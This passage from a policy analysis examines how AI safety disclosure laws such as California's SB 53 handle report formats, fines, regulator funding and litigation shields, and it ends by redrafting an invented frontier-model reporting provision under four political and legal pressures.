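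An AI developer that chooses its own test, grading method and threshold has similar freedom. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the act lets developers put the information anywhere in a larger document, such as a system card. California's earlier privacy laws also required disclosure without prescribing a format, and Shen and colleagues cite a critic who called the results "functionally useless". Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries is a modest improvement.

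If a fixed form names particular tests, developers may keep running them long after the tests no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. It would be better to fix the questions (which version, what result, what threshold) and let a regulator update the tests.

A safety provision also needs someone to reject incomplete forms. Shen and colleagues recommend naming one main agency, giving it enough resources and matching penalties to the scale of the violation. New York and Illinois make large developers share the cost of administering their laws. A regulator funded by a handful of companies may worry about upsetting them, even though the payments are compulsory. California's SB 53 includes no such charge, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

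Older laws suggest that neither penalties nor inspections are enough alone. In 2000, Congress's audit office estimated that a quarter of unions failed to file their financial reports properly each year, at a time when inspections were rare and penalties modest. Factories face high penalties for not reporting toxic releases, but no agency systematically audits their figures, so nobody knows how accurate they are.

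Hiding a safety problem saves a company money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is less than the cost of addressing the problem. Suppose Heron's developer realises before release that it has tested only an early version, and retesting would delay the release and cost $40 million in sales. The maximum fine for a violation under SB 53 is $1 million, so hiding the problem would save money even if the company were certain to get caught. Under a cap of 3 percent of revenue, like the EU's, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million. A 10 percent chance of that fine is an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the $40 million lost by retesting.

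Large fines also give developers more reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, though a minimum list limits how vague they can be. Developers would object to heavy fines for honest mistakes, but a good-faith exception like SB 53's could address that objection.

### Should safety reports be off limits in other lawsuits?

Orr writes that copyright suits have "incentivized opacity" about training data. Legislators could respond with a litigation shield, a rule that stops people from using a safety report against the developer in a lawsuit about something else. California, New York and Illinois have not adopted one. Their laws all state that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

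The closest evidence comes from hospitals. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 American hospital patients a year, and called for public reports of serious errors. Doctors and hospitals feared lawsuits, so their organisations wanted broad protection for information about errors. Trial lawyers objected, and Congress reached a stalemate.

Fung and colleagues note that researchers had found no link between disclosure in the hospital reports and liability. This offers AI developers only limited reassurance, because those reports never released information about individual patients, whereas thousands of authors can learn from a dataset's name that they have a claim.

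Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. It gives legal protection to reports that hospitals send confidentially to patient safety organisations, but not to patients' medical records. This let hospitals learn from each other's mistakes with less legal risk, but patients did not get the public reports the Institute of Medicine had wanted. An AI law should offer similar protection only in return for public reports.

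A shield would also harm copyright holders, who, as Matulionyte explains, need evidence of what a developer used. A narrow shield would stop an author from quoting the safety report in court but let her seek the same facts through discovery. She could still use the report to decide what to ask for, so the company might remain almost as secretive as it would be without a shield. A broad shield would block claims based on anything the report revealed. That would reassure the company, but it could also let the company escape liability for piracy by disclosing it in the report.

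Federal courts hear copyright cases and apply federal rules on evidence and privilege. A California law shielding safety reports from use in lawsuits could not keep one out of an author's copyright case, so only Congress could make this protection reliable.

Drafters would also need to define "unrelated" carefully. Someone injured by a model should be able to use the developer's test results, and trial lawyers would oppose a shield that prevented it.

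A simpler solution is to leave individual works out of the safety report. Test results, thresholds and model versions don't show whether a company infringed copyright, and a developer can say that it removed papers on making pathogens more dangerous without naming their publishers. Copyright holders would lose nothing they already have, and they can pursue fuller disclosure under a separate law. No AI law has yet provided a test of whether this would make developers more candid, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

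### One provision under four pressures

The following provision is invented, and working through it can test the logic of the wording but not its effect on real companies. It starts with two sentences:

> When a large frontier developer releases a frontier model, it shall publish a report that summarises its tests for dangerous capabilities and their results, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

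A legislator close to the music industry offers votes in return for a copyright amendment: "The report shall also list all copyrighted works used to train the model." The list would give the company's copyright lawyers a reason to edit its safety report, and a dispute over one album could delay the whole document. The drafters move the list to a separate section and keep the one fact about training data that affects the tests:

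> The report shall state whether the developer searched its training data for the test questions and what it found. Section 2 governs disclosure to copyright holders. A dispute under section 2 shall not delay this report.

The music industry may withdraw its support, since opponents can now delete section 2 alone. If the bill can't pass without that support, the drafters may have to promise to put both sections to a vote together.

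Privacy campaigners then object that test records contain the names and answers of volunteers. They are right, but a company could use the same objection to withhold the results. The drafters protect the people and keep the results:

> The report shall not identify any test participant or user. A developer may combine or remove details to prevent identification, but shall publish the overall result of each test.

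The published results will lose some useful detail. If only two of Heron's forty students had worked with viruses before, their scores could matter most, but publishing those scores separately might identify the students. A regulator could still read the scores without names.

Next, a trade group asks for an exemption: "Nothing in this section requires the disclosure of a trade secret." A new testing method might qualify as a secret, so a company could withhold almost everything about the test. The drafters refuse the blanket exemption, replace "summarise" with a minimum list, and give the rest to people who must keep it confidential:

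> For each kind of catastrophic risk, the report shall state whether the developer tested for it and, if so, what the test measured, the number of participants or attempts, the result, the threshold, whether the developer tested the released version, how many ways past the safeguards the testers found, and, if known, the error rate of any automated grading. A developer may not withhold these facts as trade secrets. It shall give the regulator and its auditor the full report.

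A developer might still claim that its error rate or threshold is valuable property. That claim would be weaker if the state gave notice of the disclosure requirement before the developer built the test, though the Supreme Court's ruling on raisins in *Horne* makes this less certain. For other details, the state would need a procedure for checking secrecy claims.

Finally, the developer sues on free-speech grounds. Its best target is the duty to explain in public "why the remaining risk is acceptable", which resembles the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit found probably unconstitutional. The drafters move the explanation into the confidential report. They also add a purpose, an enforcer and a severability clause. The final text reads:

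> 1. This section gives customers, researchers and officials facts about how developers test frontier models for catastrophic risks.
> 2. When a large frontier developer releases a frontier model, it shall publish a report on the regulator's standard form. For each kind of catastrophic risk, the report shall state whether the developer tested for it and, if so:
>    - what the test measured, and the number of participants or attempts
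>    - the result and the developer's threshold
>    - whether the developer tested the released version
>    - how many ways the testers found to bypass the safeguards
>    - the error rate of any automated grading, or that the developer does not know it
>    - whether the developer searched its training data for the test questions, and what it found.
> 3. A developer may not withhold these facts as trade secrets. The report shall not identify any test participant or user, but shall give the overall result of each test.
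> 4. The developer shall give the regulator and its auditor the full test records and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The regulator and auditor shall keep trade secrets and personal data confidential.
> 5. The regulator shall reject incomplete reports and may fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual revenue. Large frontier developers shall share the regulator's costs.
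> 6. Section 2 governs disclosure to copyright holders. A dispute under section 2 shall not delay this report.
> 7. If a court finds any paragraph or listed item invalid, the rest remains in force.

The state could more easily defend a requirement to explain the decision confidentially, but an outside biologist could no longer read the company's argument for releasing the model and check it for flaws.

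Under this text, Heron's developer would have to publish its results, its threshold, the number of ways past the safeguards and the grader's error rate. It would also have to disclose that it had tested only an early version. The wordings that got past the safeguards and the grader's training method would stay out of the public report.

The company could still comply by running an easy test and reporting it honestly. To prevent that, legislators would need to impose a separate duty to run adequate tests, and there would need to be a regulator able to judge what counts as adequate.
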